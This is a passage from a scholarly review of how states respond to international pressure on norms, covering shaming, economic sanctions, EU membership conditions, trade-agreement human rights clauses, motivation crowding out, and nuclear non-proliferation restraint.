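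The pattern resembles decoupling, since more visible practices improve while less visible ones stay the same or get worse. But critics are most active where abuse is already rising, so violence could well have increased without their criticism. More publicity also brings more investigators, who find more abuse.

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied how a state's ties to its critics affect its response to criticism in the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members take turns having their human rights records examined by other governments. The reviewing governments make recommendations, which the state under review can accept or decline. Governments were more lenient towards their friends and allies, but states were more likely to accept a recommendation from a friend than a substantively identical one from a government with fewer ties to them.

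This result is good evidence for acculturation, and close to the test that the British files on genocide could not provide. The content of the recommendation was the same, so its merits cannot explain the difference. Material pressure could explain part of it, because allies often have aid or arms to withhold. Accepting a recommendation in Geneva is only another formal commitment, so the result shows whose opinion governments care to satisfy in public, but not how they act at home.

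Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) extends the argument to defiance. A leader whom a rival power denounces can present the criticism as an attack on the nation and gain support at home by rejecting it. The same criticism from a partner is harder to dismiss, and ignoring it puts a valued relationship at risk. But the partner also risks that relationship by criticizing. Governments therefore tend to criticize their adversaries, which risks little and may even please their own voters, and to spare the countries most likely to listen. If that is right, a weak average effect of shaming reflects governments' poor choice of targets more than any weakness in status pressure itself.

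### Whether pressure on one abuse leads to others

Hafner-Burton's second explanation, that governments offset reforms with new violence, raises the possibility that status pressure does harm even when it leads to reform. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2021), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, sort such claims into three kinds. Outside pressure might provoke a backlash. It might force a trade-off, as when spending on one right leaves less money for another. Or it might lead to counteraction, in which a government replaces the abuse that critics are watching with one they are not watching or cannot easily see.

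Strezhnev and colleagues concentrate on counteraction. The usual evidence for it is a pair of correlations, in which the targeted abuse falls and another rises after an intervention such as a treaty or a campaign of criticism. They argue that this is not enough, because the second abuse might have risen for reasons unrelated to the fall in the first.

Imagine that a campaign against torture leads to 10 fewer cases in a year and that disappearances rise by 4. If the campaign had no influence on disappearances except through the decline in torture, then every case of torture avoided led to 0.4 of a disappearance, and counteraction looks serious. But the campaign may also have emboldened protesters, and the police may have made some of them disappear. Call this direct effect *d*. The amount of substitution is then

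(4 − *d*) / 10

If *d* is 4, there was no substitution. If the campaign also made the police more cautious about disappearances, so that *d* is −2, substitution was 0.6, worse than it first appeared. The two correlations are the same in every case, so they cannot show which of these happened.

The assumption that *d* is zero also underlies instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside event to isolate the effect of one thing on another. It is a demanding assumption here because a campaign prominent enough to change how a government treats prisoners is likely to affect other things too. Strezhnev and colleagues propose varying *d* and reporting how much the conclusion depends on it. They re-examined two prominent findings of counteraction this way and found weak evidence for both.

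Two of the three researchers have published work on the benefits of treaties and ratings, so they have some stake in the answer, but their argument holds regardless of who makes it. By the same logic, weak evidence of substitution does not show that governments never substitute. This test also does not address backlash, the danger we would expect from Terman's account when the critic is a rival.

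## Material pressure through rewards, sanctions and conditions

A government that gains enough from an abuse can put up with criticism of it. Other states may then try to make the abuse more expensive, or pay the government to end it. Whether this works depends on what the government gains by breaking the norm (*B*), the chance that others catch and punish it (*p*), the size of the penalty (*S*) and any reward for complying (*R*). A government that weighs nothing else complies when

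*pS* + *R* ≥ *B*

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to a government, the penalty is 300 and there is no reward for complying. If the chance of punishment is 0.25, the expected penalty is only 75, so the government violates. At 0.4 the expected penalty is 120, so it complies. The threshold for compliance is a one in three chance of punishment. If the chance can't rise above 0.25, a reward of 25 for complying would make up the difference.

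A reward of 25 is enough only if the donor pays it solely to governments that comply. Donors often pay unless they catch a government cheating, so rewards, like sanctions, depend on inspections. Because a cheating government loses the reward only when it is caught, the condition becomes *p*(*S* + *R*) ≥ *B*, and the donor in the example has to offer 100 instead of 25.

### Why other governments often fail to punish

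The chance of punishment depends on other governments' willingness to punish as well as on detection. If inspectors detect four violations in five and other governments punish half of those, *p* is 0.4. If they punish only three in ten of the detected violations, *p* falls to 0.24 and the government in the example goes back to violating, even though the detection rate hasn't changed.

Sanctions are expensive for the state that imposes them. *International Economic Sanctions* lists lost trade, enforcement costs and the risk of retaliation. It also describes a model by Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the sanctioning state can bear its costs for longer than the target can resist.

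Each state would also prefer that others did the punishing. Suppose ten governments would each gain 20 from ending an abuse, but a government that imposed sanctions to end it would lose 50. Together they would gain 200, but any one that acted alone would be 30 worse off, so each waits for the others. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, suggests that international organizations develop penalties for countries that free-ride on others' sanctions, though imposing those penalties would also burden whoever did it.

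States outside the coalition can weaken sanctions by taking over the trade that its members give up. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, cite an estimate that China and India took 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent in early 2023, after European buyers had largely withdrawn. Alternative trading partners weaken nuclear sanctions and controls on chip exports in the same way. A target that expects to find other buyers, or expects the coalition to lose resolve, has little reason to believe a threat of sanctions.

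Goodman and Jinks thought this "enforcement deficit" especially severe in human rights. When a state breaks a trade agreement, it hurts foreign exporters, who press their governments to respond, and those governments can raise tariffs. When a state tortures its own prisoners, no foreign industry loses money, and other governments cannot punish it by torturing their own citizens.

The record only partly supports this. Felbermayr and colleagues find that human rights is the objective sanctioning governments cite most often in the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Governments do act, then, but mostly through measures that cost them little economically. Only about a fifth of the sanctions in force between pairs of countries in 2023 restricted trade, and the rest were measures such as travel bans and asset freezes. Felbermayr and colleagues also report research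 finding that sanctioning governments are more likely to give up when their aim is human rights. The deficit seems to lie less in the number of punishments than in how much governments will sacrifice to maintain them.

### Conditions for joining Europe

A membership organization can apply pressure more easily, because its members can keep an applicant out without giving up anything they already have. In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, Kelley (2004) studied how European organizations used this advantage in the 1990s to change policy towards Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia and ethnic Hungarians in Slovakia and Romania.

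Of the three organizations involved, the European Union and the Council of Europe could make admission depend on a change in the law. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) could not, because all four countries already belonged to it, so it relied on visits, letters and advice from Max van der Stoel, its High Commissioner on National Minorities. Kelley calls such methods "socialization-based", a category that includes persuasion as well as the praise and shaming that Goodman and Jinks class as acculturation.

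Kelley interviewed 76 people and divided minority legislation from 1991 to 1999 into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. For each case, she recorded how strong domestic opposition was, whether European organizations were involved, whether they explicitly tied the issue to membership, and whether the outcome met international standards.

When no organization was involved, 4 of 20 outcomes met the standards at least partly, compared with 23 of 44 when organizations were involved. Nearly all of the difference came from conditions. Outcomes fully met the standards in almost three-quarters of the 19 cases with membership conditions, but in only 2 of the other 25, where the organizations used socialization alone. In Kelley's statistical model, which controlled for domestic opposition, the estimated chance that an outcome would fully meet the standards despite strong opposition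 was 3 per cent with socialization alone and 57 per cent when the organizations added conditions.

European organizations used both a membership condition and advice to change Latvia's citizenship law. After independence, about 700,000 residents had no citizenship, and in June 1994 parliament passed a law with strict naturalization quotas. One influential proposal would have admitted about 2,000 people a year, so naturalizing everyone would have taken 350 years. The Council of Europe had told Latvian delegates that it would not admit the country with quotas in place, which gave parliament a reason to drop them. Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs asked the president to send the law back, and within weeks parliament replaced the quotas with a system of staged "windows" that the European organizations had helped design.

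Van der Stoel had argued since the early 1990s that Estonia should give citizenship to stateless children. The government began to act only after the EU took up the issue in July 1997, and it proposed an amendment days before a summit at which EU leaders would choose countries for membership talks. Parliament passed the law in December 1998, a month after another critical EU report. One member who changed her vote recalled colleagues saying in speeches that they were giving way to international pressure. By contrast, the Council of Europe admitted Romania in 1993 on the promise of a minorities law. It could then no longer use admission as an incentive, and the law never passed.

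Russian pressure is a poor alternative explanation for the Baltic concessions. Kelley argues that if it had been decisive, the Baltic states would have passed their best laws in the early 1990s, when Russia still had more than 100,000 military personnel in the region, but they did not.

The organizations always tried to persuade when they imposed conditions, so the statistics can't show what conditions would have achieved alone. Kelley therefore asked, case by case, whether the outcome would have been the same without the persuasion. Council of Europe representatives made no visits to Latvia between January and August 1994, when parliament passed the quotas and then dropped them. In Slovakia, members of the governing coalition twice voted for a penal code that could have been used against Hungarian politicians. Some then defected and helped defeat it in February 1997, as the EU was preparing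 its report on the applicants. There had been little attempt at persuasion in the few months since the previous vote, and the text had become milder, which should have made it easier to support. Politicians in all four countries also rarely defended their concessions as right, and talked instead about getting into Europe.

Kelley concludes that conditions motivated most of the changes, while socialization often guided their content. The evidence that conditions motivated the changes is strong, though not as strong as the percentages suggest. She coded the 64 cases from her own case studies, so the statistics and the narratives are not independent. The organizations also chose where to attach conditions, and conditions usually followed years of persuasion, which may have prepared some politicians to give way. The close match in timing between concessions and EU meetings is better evidence,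 because slow changes of mind would not produce it.

Kelley's results are also a hard test for Checkel's theory of persuasion. The states were in transition, wanted to join the group advising them, and had years of face-to-face discussion with it. But parliaments settled these questions in public, where Checkel expects persuasion to fail. Kelley measured laws rather than beliefs, so van der Stoel may have convinced some legislators without convincing a majority.

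Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, in *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), examined when EU conditions work across a wide range of rules. In their model, a government adopts a rule if the EU's reward outweighs the domestic disadvantages of adopting it. Adoption is more likely when the EU states its conditions clearly, when the reward is large and close at hand, when the government believes both the promise of entry and the threat of exclusion, and when few powerful people at home stand to lose. They found that candidates adopted EU rules unevenly until membership became a credible prospect, and then in large numbers.

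Delay and doubt can reduce the value of even a large reward. If membership is worth 500 in ten years' time and a government discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, it is worth about 193 today. If the government thinks it has only an even chance of getting in, the value falls to about 96, slightly less than a domestic cost of 100.

In Kelley's cases, domestic opposition mattered surprisingly little once the EU or the Council of Europe had set conditions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier give more weight to what a government stands to lose at home, above all where a rule threatens its hold on power. Kelley's data offer some support for this. Under Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia and Ion Iliescu in Romania, 12 of 17 outcomes failed to meet the standards, and Mečiar resisted EU conditions on election rules and minority languages. An ordinary government could overcome opposition from nationalist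 voters by citing EU conditions. A leader whose own position depended on the old rules had much more to lose by complying (a larger *B*), and the benefits of membership would go mostly to other people.

### How often economic sanctions succeed

Few sanctioning states have anything as valuable to offer as EU membership. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the best-known early dataset, judged that 34 per cent of the sanctions imposed between 1900 and 1990 had succeeded. Robert Pape re-examined their cases and counted only 5 per cent as successes. The New York Times (2022), using the Global Sanctions Database, reported that sanctions had completely achieved 35 per cent of their goals. EXEL Magazine gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent from the database's research team.

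Much of the disagreement over how often sanctions work is about what to count. Of the 455 cases in the Global Sanctions Database that cite human rights, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success and another 40 per cent are still in force. The success rate is about 40 per cent if unfinished cases count as failures, but about two-thirds if they are left out. The second figure is surely too high, because the database relies on official statements, and a government that wants to drop its sanctions has a motive to declare that they worked.

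*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. The final outcome is known for 1,024 of them.

| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, wholly or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave way or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |
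| The sanctioning side did better than the target, in the coders' judgement | 32% | 44% |

Including threats matters because a target that expects to give in eventually should do so before sanctions start, to avoid the damage. Suppose states threaten 100 governments and 40 give in at once. The states then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although the policy worked in 55 of the 100 cases. Imposed sanctions look weak because they fall on the governments most determined to resist or least convinced by the threat.

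Morgan and colleagues found that threats alone succeeded somewhat more often than imposed sanctions. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, 46 per cent of the cases that went no further than a threat succeeded, compared with 37 per cent of those in which sanctions followed. Threats alone produced 262 of the 576 successes. Including them raises the overall success rate only from 37 to 41 per cent, partly because it also adds idle threats. No dataset can include the governments that behaved well because they foresaw a penalty, so even the higher rate may understate what sanctions achieve.

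A sanction can succeed without advancing an international norm, because whoever has the means to apply material pressure can use it for their own ends. Nearly half of these cases were trade disputes. Another 71 were American threats after the creation of the International Criminal Court, most of them meant to make its members sign treaties that would exempt Americans from prosecution.

Targets of sanctions gave way in 51 per cent of multilateral cases and 31 per cent of unilateral ones. A coalition does more economic damage and leaves the target fewer places to trade. But a demand that many states support also puts more social pressure on the target, so acculturation could explain part of the difference.

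### Human rights terms in trade agreements

Trade agreements offer one way around the weak enforcement of international norms, because they already provide benefits that members can withdraw. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton distinguished "hard" terms, which make those benefits depend on respect for human rights, from "soft" terms, which only affirm the principle. The Cotonou Agreement between the EU and African, Caribbean and Pacific states has hard terms, while the treaty of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa has soft ones.

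She expected hard terms to work faster than persuasion and to keep influencing a ruler's successor, whereas persuasion would have to start again with each new ruler.

After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the European Community set aside 22 million ECU, its accounting currency, for reconstruction on condition that the new government respected basic rights. Before the first payment, the Rwandan army committed a massacre while clearing a refugee camp. The Community withheld the money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible. France, meanwhile, continued its own aid. In Pakistan, the threat of a penalty was enough to bring about a new law. After trade unions complained about forced child labour, the European Commission considered banning imports, and Pakistan passed a law against child labour, though enforcement remained poor.

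Hafner-Burton then compared up to 176 states between 1976 and 2001, scoring political terror from 1 to 5. Members of agreements with hard terms became less repressive, though the effect was modest. Agreements with soft terms made no significant difference, and neither did ratifying human rights treaties. For a state at the worst level, hard terms reduced the chance of still being there a year later from 47 to 40 per cent. A state one level better was about 6 percentage points more likely to improve. The result held when she controlled for changes common to all countries in each year, which should remove much of the drift in reporting that Fariss described.

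Hafner-Burton's data do not establish that conditions made the difference. The estimated effect of soft terms (−0.265) was as large as that of hard terms (−0.255), but missed statistical significance because the estimate was less precise. Selection is also a problem. She found that repressive states were about as likely as others to join agreements with hard terms, but that poor, democratizing states were the most likely to join, and they might have improved anyway. Later researchers matched members with similar non-members, using agreements up to 2009, and concluded that trade agreements probably have no effect on human rights after accounting for who joins.

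The EU has also applied its human rights conditions unevenly. In *The Power Politics of Regime Complexity*, Hafner-Burton describes a clause in the EU's 1992 agreements with Albania and the Baltic states that let either side suspend the agreement at once if the other violated human rights. Some member governments objected, and the EU replaced it with a clause that made suspension a last resort. The EU has since opened consultations or suspended aid in countries such as Togo, Fiji and Haiti but has kept trading with other repressive governments, mainly because certain members protect their partners, especially former colonies.

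Strict conditions have failed for different reasons. Zimbabwe's government gave up the benefits rather than reform because the penalty was too small compared with what it stood to lose by reforming. With China and Russia, the states that could have applied pressure lacked the resolve to do so, and stricter penalties on paper would not have changed that.

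## When incentives weaken or strengthen commitment

The condition for compliance under material pressure, *pS* + *R* ≥ *B*, describes a government that weighs only costs and benefits. If officials already accept a norm to some degree, a reward or penalty may also change how much that acceptance influences their decision.

A reward or penalty can weaken an existing moral or social motive, which is called crowding out, or strengthen it, which is called crowding in. Economists have usually assumed that neither happens, and that paying people to do what they think is right just adds a second motive to the first. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call this the separability assumption in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*. They reviewed fifty experiments that tested it, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, and found that it often fails.

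### The day-care fine

In the best-known study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for delays of ten minutes or more. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

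| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but treated the fine as a price for extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not depend on guilt. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing the centres' reaction, and ending the fine gave them no new reason to worry.

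A government could learn from a modest sanction in the same way. Ministers who feared losing a trade agreement might be relieved when the response is only a travel ban.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment and this time recorded each family's behaviour. Lateness rose again in the centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had already been late most often. This fits poorly with the guilt explanation, since one would expect the most punctual parents to have had the most guilt to lose.

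The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining parents in January 2013 for collecting children late from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Comparing one year with the next is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and any one of these features could explain the different result. The threat of exclusion alone may have been enough, because it meant that lateness could still have a serious consequence, which the Haifa fine had seemed to rule out.

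When researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. These predictions are weaker evidence than the Haifa parents' actual behavior, but they are another reason not to treat Haifa as the normal case.

### Why a reward or penalty can backfire

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort the experiments by the likely cause of crowding out, though many fit more than one. In about half of the fifty experiments, the incentive seems to have made people stop seeing the decision as a moral one.

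Their clearest evidence for this comes from fifteen societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to American students. Participants divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Muslims and Christians gave 23 per cent more than people outside the world religions. But when an onlooker could fine ungenerous givers, this difference almost disappeared, and people in only two of the fifteen societies gave significantly more than they had without the threat.

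The Swiss nuclear waste survey fits this explanation too. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes, first without compensation and then with it. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on their 1997 article, reports that acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent among 305 residents. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The size of the offer made no difference, which suggests that people objected to payment itself rather than to the amount. But survey answers were not binding, and some residents may have refused in the hope of a better offer.

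People also draw conclusions about whoever imposes an incentive. In one German experiment, an investor sent money to a partner, the experimenter tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. The investor said how much he or she wanted back and could threaten a fine for returning less. When the investor demanded most of the gains, partners who were threatened with a fine returned only 22 per cent of what they could have kept, while those whose investor chose not to threaten one returned 60 per cent. When the demand left the partner at least half of the gains, the threat made no significant difference. By this logic, the sanctions most likely to backfire are those that plainly serve the state imposing them, like the American threats against members of the International Criminal Court.

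Control can signal distrust even without a greedy demand. In a Swiss experiment with 804 students, those playing employers could set a minimum output for a worker or let the worker choose. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum, and most of them described the minimum as a sign of distrust.

A reward can also hide whether someone acted from principle. When researchers in Sweden offered students money to take the health examination required to become blood donors, the share of women who agreed fell from 52 to 30 per cent. Letting them give the money to charity removed the effect, perhaps because they could again show that they were not doing it for money. The offer made no difference among men.

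### A small model

Suppose that complying with a norm costs a government 10. Its commitment to the norm is worth *v*, and any outside incentive is worth *m*. It complies when

*v* + *m* ≥ 10

A government with a *v* of 11 complies without payment. Now suppose that any incentive, however small, cuts *v* to 6.

| Situation | *v* | *m* | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 11 | 0 | 11 | Complies |
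| Small incentive | 6 | 2 | 8 | Violates |
| Large incentive | 6 | 6 | 12 | Complies |
| Incentive removed, commitment recovers | 11 | 0 | 11 | Complies |
| Incentive removed, commitment does not recover | 6 | 0 | 6 | Violates |

Any incentive smaller than 4 is worse than none. A donor who pays 6 sees the government comply and may conclude that the payment worked, although the government would have complied for nothing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn against this inference. In one experiment, 192 German students could contribute to a group project. Without a bonus, they gave 37 units, although self-interest alone would have led them to give 25. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, they gave 53, compared with 50 from self-interest alone. The bonus raised total contributions but reduced what students gave beyond their own interest from 12 units to 3.

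Crowding out is therefore not always a reason to use smaller incentives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the policymaker to a doctor who finds a treatment weaker than expected and might either stop it or raise the dose. In the model, a small incentive is the worst choice, but a large one works as long as someone keeps paying it.

Commitment may recover after an incentive ends if the incentive only changed how people saw the situation, but the loss lasts if it changed what they value. In a Swiss experiment, people who had experienced an incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less after it ended than people who had never experienced it. About a fifth of the fifty experiments had results consistent with a lasting change in values, but none ran long enough to show how such a change would develop over years.

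### When a penalty strengthens commitment

Roughly three in ten of the experiments found crowding in. In one, Colombian villagers decided how much to take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took 44 per cent less than a self-interested person would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 per cent less than a self-interested person facing the same fine would have. A larger fine had almost no further effect. The researcher, Juan Camilo Cárdenas, concluded that the fine worked as a signal that the resource mattered to everyone, not as a price. Similarly, turnout fell in Switzerland when the authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting, but making it easier to vote by post had no effect.

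Ireland's tax on plastic bags, introduced in 2002, cut their use by 94 per cent within two weeks. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast it with the Haifa fine, for which the centres gave no reason. The Irish government ran a publicity campaign beforehand to explain the tax, and shoppers had to ask for a bag in front of other people. These differences are a plausible explanation for the tax's success, but some shoppers probably just wanted to avoid the charge.

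A penalty can also protect people who comply from being exploited by those who do not. At Hokkaido University in Japan, students contributed more to a common fund when they knew others would be punished for failing to contribute, even though they faced no punishment themselves. They seem to have wanted to cooperate but not to be taken advantage of. A government is in a similar position when it would accept a limit on its own conduct only if its rivals kept to the same limit.

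The effect of a penalty also depends on who chooses it. In another Swiss experiment, a mild sanction did little when the experimenter imposed it, but contributions rose when the group had voted for it. A treaty's members might therefore accept penalties they adopted themselves more readily than the same penalties imposed by an outside power.

### Later studies and meta-analyses

Psychologists have studied crowding out the longest. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of whether people would still freely choose an activity after being rewarded for it. Rewards for taking part reduced free choice of the activity by 0.40 of a standard deviation, and rewards for doing well reduced it by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33. These effects are moderate, and they concern interest in a task rather than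 belief that something is right.

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of forty years of studies, found that people's own motivation mattered less to their performance when rewards depended directly on results. It also found that incentives and people's own motivation do not necessarily work against each other. Incentives better predicted how much work people did, while motivation better predicted how well they did it.

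Irsova reports that in economists' field experiments, financial incentives have no effect on performance or a tiny one after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Crowding out could explain this by cancelling the incentive's benefit, but it could also be that people respond little to money.

The evidence on generosity is more mixed. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) was successfully replicated in 2024. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collecting for charity raised less when they received a small payment than when they received nothing, and most when they received a non-monetary reward. But *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), which covers nearly 14,000 American blood drives, found that rewards increased donations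 and that larger rewards increased them more. Much of the increase came from donors who left nearby drives that offered no reward. Similarly, a donor government could overestimate the effect of its payments if they merely drew officials away from unfunded reforms.

Incentives sometimes crowd out people's own motivation, depending on the setting. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that well-designed incentives can work with little crowding out, but that incentives may do harm when people see them as payment for a service rather than as thanks.

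### From individuals to governments

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals who decided alone and received the reward themselves. When a government earns a reward, the money goes to the treasury, and the judge or minister who believes in the norm may receive none of it. The decision also depends on many people. Suppose 45 members of a 100-seat parliament support a law on principle. An offer of aid wins over 12 others but offends 4 of the original supporters, who then vote against it. The law still passes with 53 votes, so the state's behaviour shows no sign of the crowding out that has occurred.

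In the review by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the evidence closest to international politics comes from surveys in 2005 and 2006 of Jewish settlers in the West Bank, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. About half of each group regarded their side's claims, such as the claim to Jerusalem, as sacred. Those who did expressed more anger at a compromise, and more support for violence against it, if it included money for their own side. This suggests that a payment can make a concession harder for leaders to defend at home, even if the leaders themselves would welcome the payment.

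People in different countries may also interpret the same incentive differently. In one experiment, letting investors punish partners who betrayed them made Saudi investors more trusting and American investors less so.

Goodman and Jinks's chapter *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* (2013) brought the question of crowding out into the study of human rights. They addressed the "spiral model", Risse, Ropp and Sikkink's account of how governments move from denial to compliance. In this model, force, material rewards, persuasion and help with capacity building all push in the same direction. Goodman and Jinks call this assumption "empirically suspect". Researchers had noticed backlash, they argue, but backlash is only the most obvious way one kind of influence can undermine another. The officials concerned may not notice some effects. Goodman and Jinks ask researchers to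 study how the mechanisms interact, whether their order matters, and how treaty design could reduce the harm.

The small model helps show why order might matter. Suppose an incentive always takes 5 off a government's commitment, and a government starts at 9, just short of the 10 it needs to comply. A reward of 2 leaves it at 6, further from complying than before, when a little more persuasion would have been enough. A government that starts at 1 has little commitment to lose, and persuasion alone would take a long time. An outside power might pay it to comply while trying to persuade it, then stop paying once its underlying commitment had reached 10, if commitment recovers when payment ends. If the loss is permanent, persuasion would have to raise underlying commitment to 15.

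Experiments support the assumption that incentives can do more damage to commitment in people who are strongly committed to begin with. If governments respond the same way, the riskiest ones to reward are those that already partly believe in the norm. The European conditions of the 1990s mostly addressed parliaments that opposed the minority laws, so they had little conviction to weaken. But politicians there told voters they were acting to get into Europe, which would have made it hard to tell who also thought the laws were right.

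### Compliance after joining the European Union

Eight post-communist countries joined the EU in 2004. Ulrich Sedelmeier examined the legal proceedings that the European Commission opens against members for breaking EU law, and found that in the first four years nearly all of the eight had better records than nearly all of the older members. Researchers had expected compliance to fall after countries joined, because the EU could no longer refuse them admission.

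This is evidence against the simple view that governments comply only until they collect the reward. But material pressure continued after accession, since members can still face fines and lose funds. The proceedings are also a better measure of whether a country has passed the required laws than of whether anyone applies them. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied EU employment law in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, and found that much of it was not applied in practice because courts and labour inspectors did little to enforce it.

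Commitments to democracy and the rule of law proved less secure. Governments in Hungary after 2010 and in Poland after 2015 weakened the independence of their courts, although the EU had made a working rule of law a condition of entry. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious breach, but only if all the other members first agree that one exists, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other.

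Both countries changed course after a new party took power, years after accession, and other countries that had met the same conditions did not follow them. The timing suggests that elections, rather than crowding out, were the cause. Many politicians may also never have believed in the norms. Weak commitment leads to the same violation when the incentive goes, whether it was always weak or the incentive weakened it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what politicians believed before the EU set its conditions.

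### Should states be rewarded for respecting rights?

International lawyers have debated a related question since 2021, when Anne van Aaken and Betül Simsek argued that their field had neglected rewards. They distinguish rewards for joining a treaty from rewards for complying with it. One of their proposals is for United Nations treaty bodies to single out the best-performing countries in their reports.

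McInerney-Lankford, in *Rewarding in International Human Rights Law?*, agrees that rewards deserve more attention but doubts that they suit human rights. Compliance depends largely on courts, parliaments and campaigners within the country, and it isn't clear what citizens could offer their government in return for respecting their rights, or why they should have to offer anything. Rewarding compliance would also require measuring whether people actually enjoy their rights, which takes years of careful monitoring, whereas anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty.

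McInerney-Lankford's main objection to rewarding compliance is moral. On this view, states should respect human dignity because it is right, and it would be absurd to reward a government for not torturing people. McInerney-Lankford adds that rewards might crowd out other reasons for complying and weaken the law's power to express what a society condemns, but offers no evidence that this crowding out happens to governments. The moral objection also doesn't settle what to do about a government that tortures now and would stop for money, since its prisoners would gain from the bargain, however distasteful it is.

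The objection is weaker against van Aaken and Simsek's proposal to single out good performers, because public recognition doesn't attach money to compliance. In the psychological experiments, praise increased motivation while payment reduced it. But recognition would still be a form of status pressure, and like other such pressure it would encourage visible reforms.

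## Evidence from nuclear, chemical and landmine agreements

Most research on status pressure concerns human rights, so its findings may not carry over to agreements that require states to give up a military option. Unlike ending torture, giving up nuclear weapons or landmines might make a country easier to invade, and its generals will probably warn the government of this. Other states also have more reason to punish violations of weapons agreements, because a neighbour's weapons can threaten them.

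### Rublee on nuclear restraint

Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, set out to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Rublee had pointed out in an earlier article that only four states acquired them in the almost forty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, although many more had the money and the scientists.

Rublee uses social psychology to distinguish persuasion, social conformity and identification. A persuaded government no longer wants the bomb. Under social conformity, a government's preferences stay the same, but it refrains from building one to gain social benefits or avoid social penalties. Under identification, it follows the example of another state that matters to it, because it wants to or out of habit. Goodman and Jinks would count both conformity and identification as acculturation, but the two could lead to different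 decisions in a crisis. A conformist government might build a bomb once approval seemed worth less than protection, while one that identified with an ally would look at what the ally did.

The book examines how far each of the three processes accounts for nuclear restraint in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. This allows for mixed cases, which seems right for such different histories. Japan and West Germany had American protection. Sweden was neutral and studied building a bomb before dropping the idea. Libya bought weapons technology in secret and renounced it in 2003, after years of sanctions. Egypt pursued a nuclear option from about 1960 and had closed the programme by 1973. Norms were at most one of several constraints on Egypt, since foreign suppliers had withheld technology and President Nasser was in a power struggle with the head of the armed forces.

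All five countries ended up without nuclear weapons. To show that social pressure made the difference, a study should also include states that felt similar pressure but built them anyway.

Other scholars explain some of the same cases differently. Hymans argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* that so many Japanese institutions can block a change in nuclear policy that a government would struggle to build a bomb even if it wanted one. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons studied how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba decided whether to join the NPT, and concluded that American influence drove adherence, not security concerns, ideas of fairness or domestic economic considerations. In Gibbons's account, ordinary diplomacy is enough for states closely tied to the United States. More distant states need inducements or coordinated pressure, and hostile states may face threats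 of aid cuts or even force.

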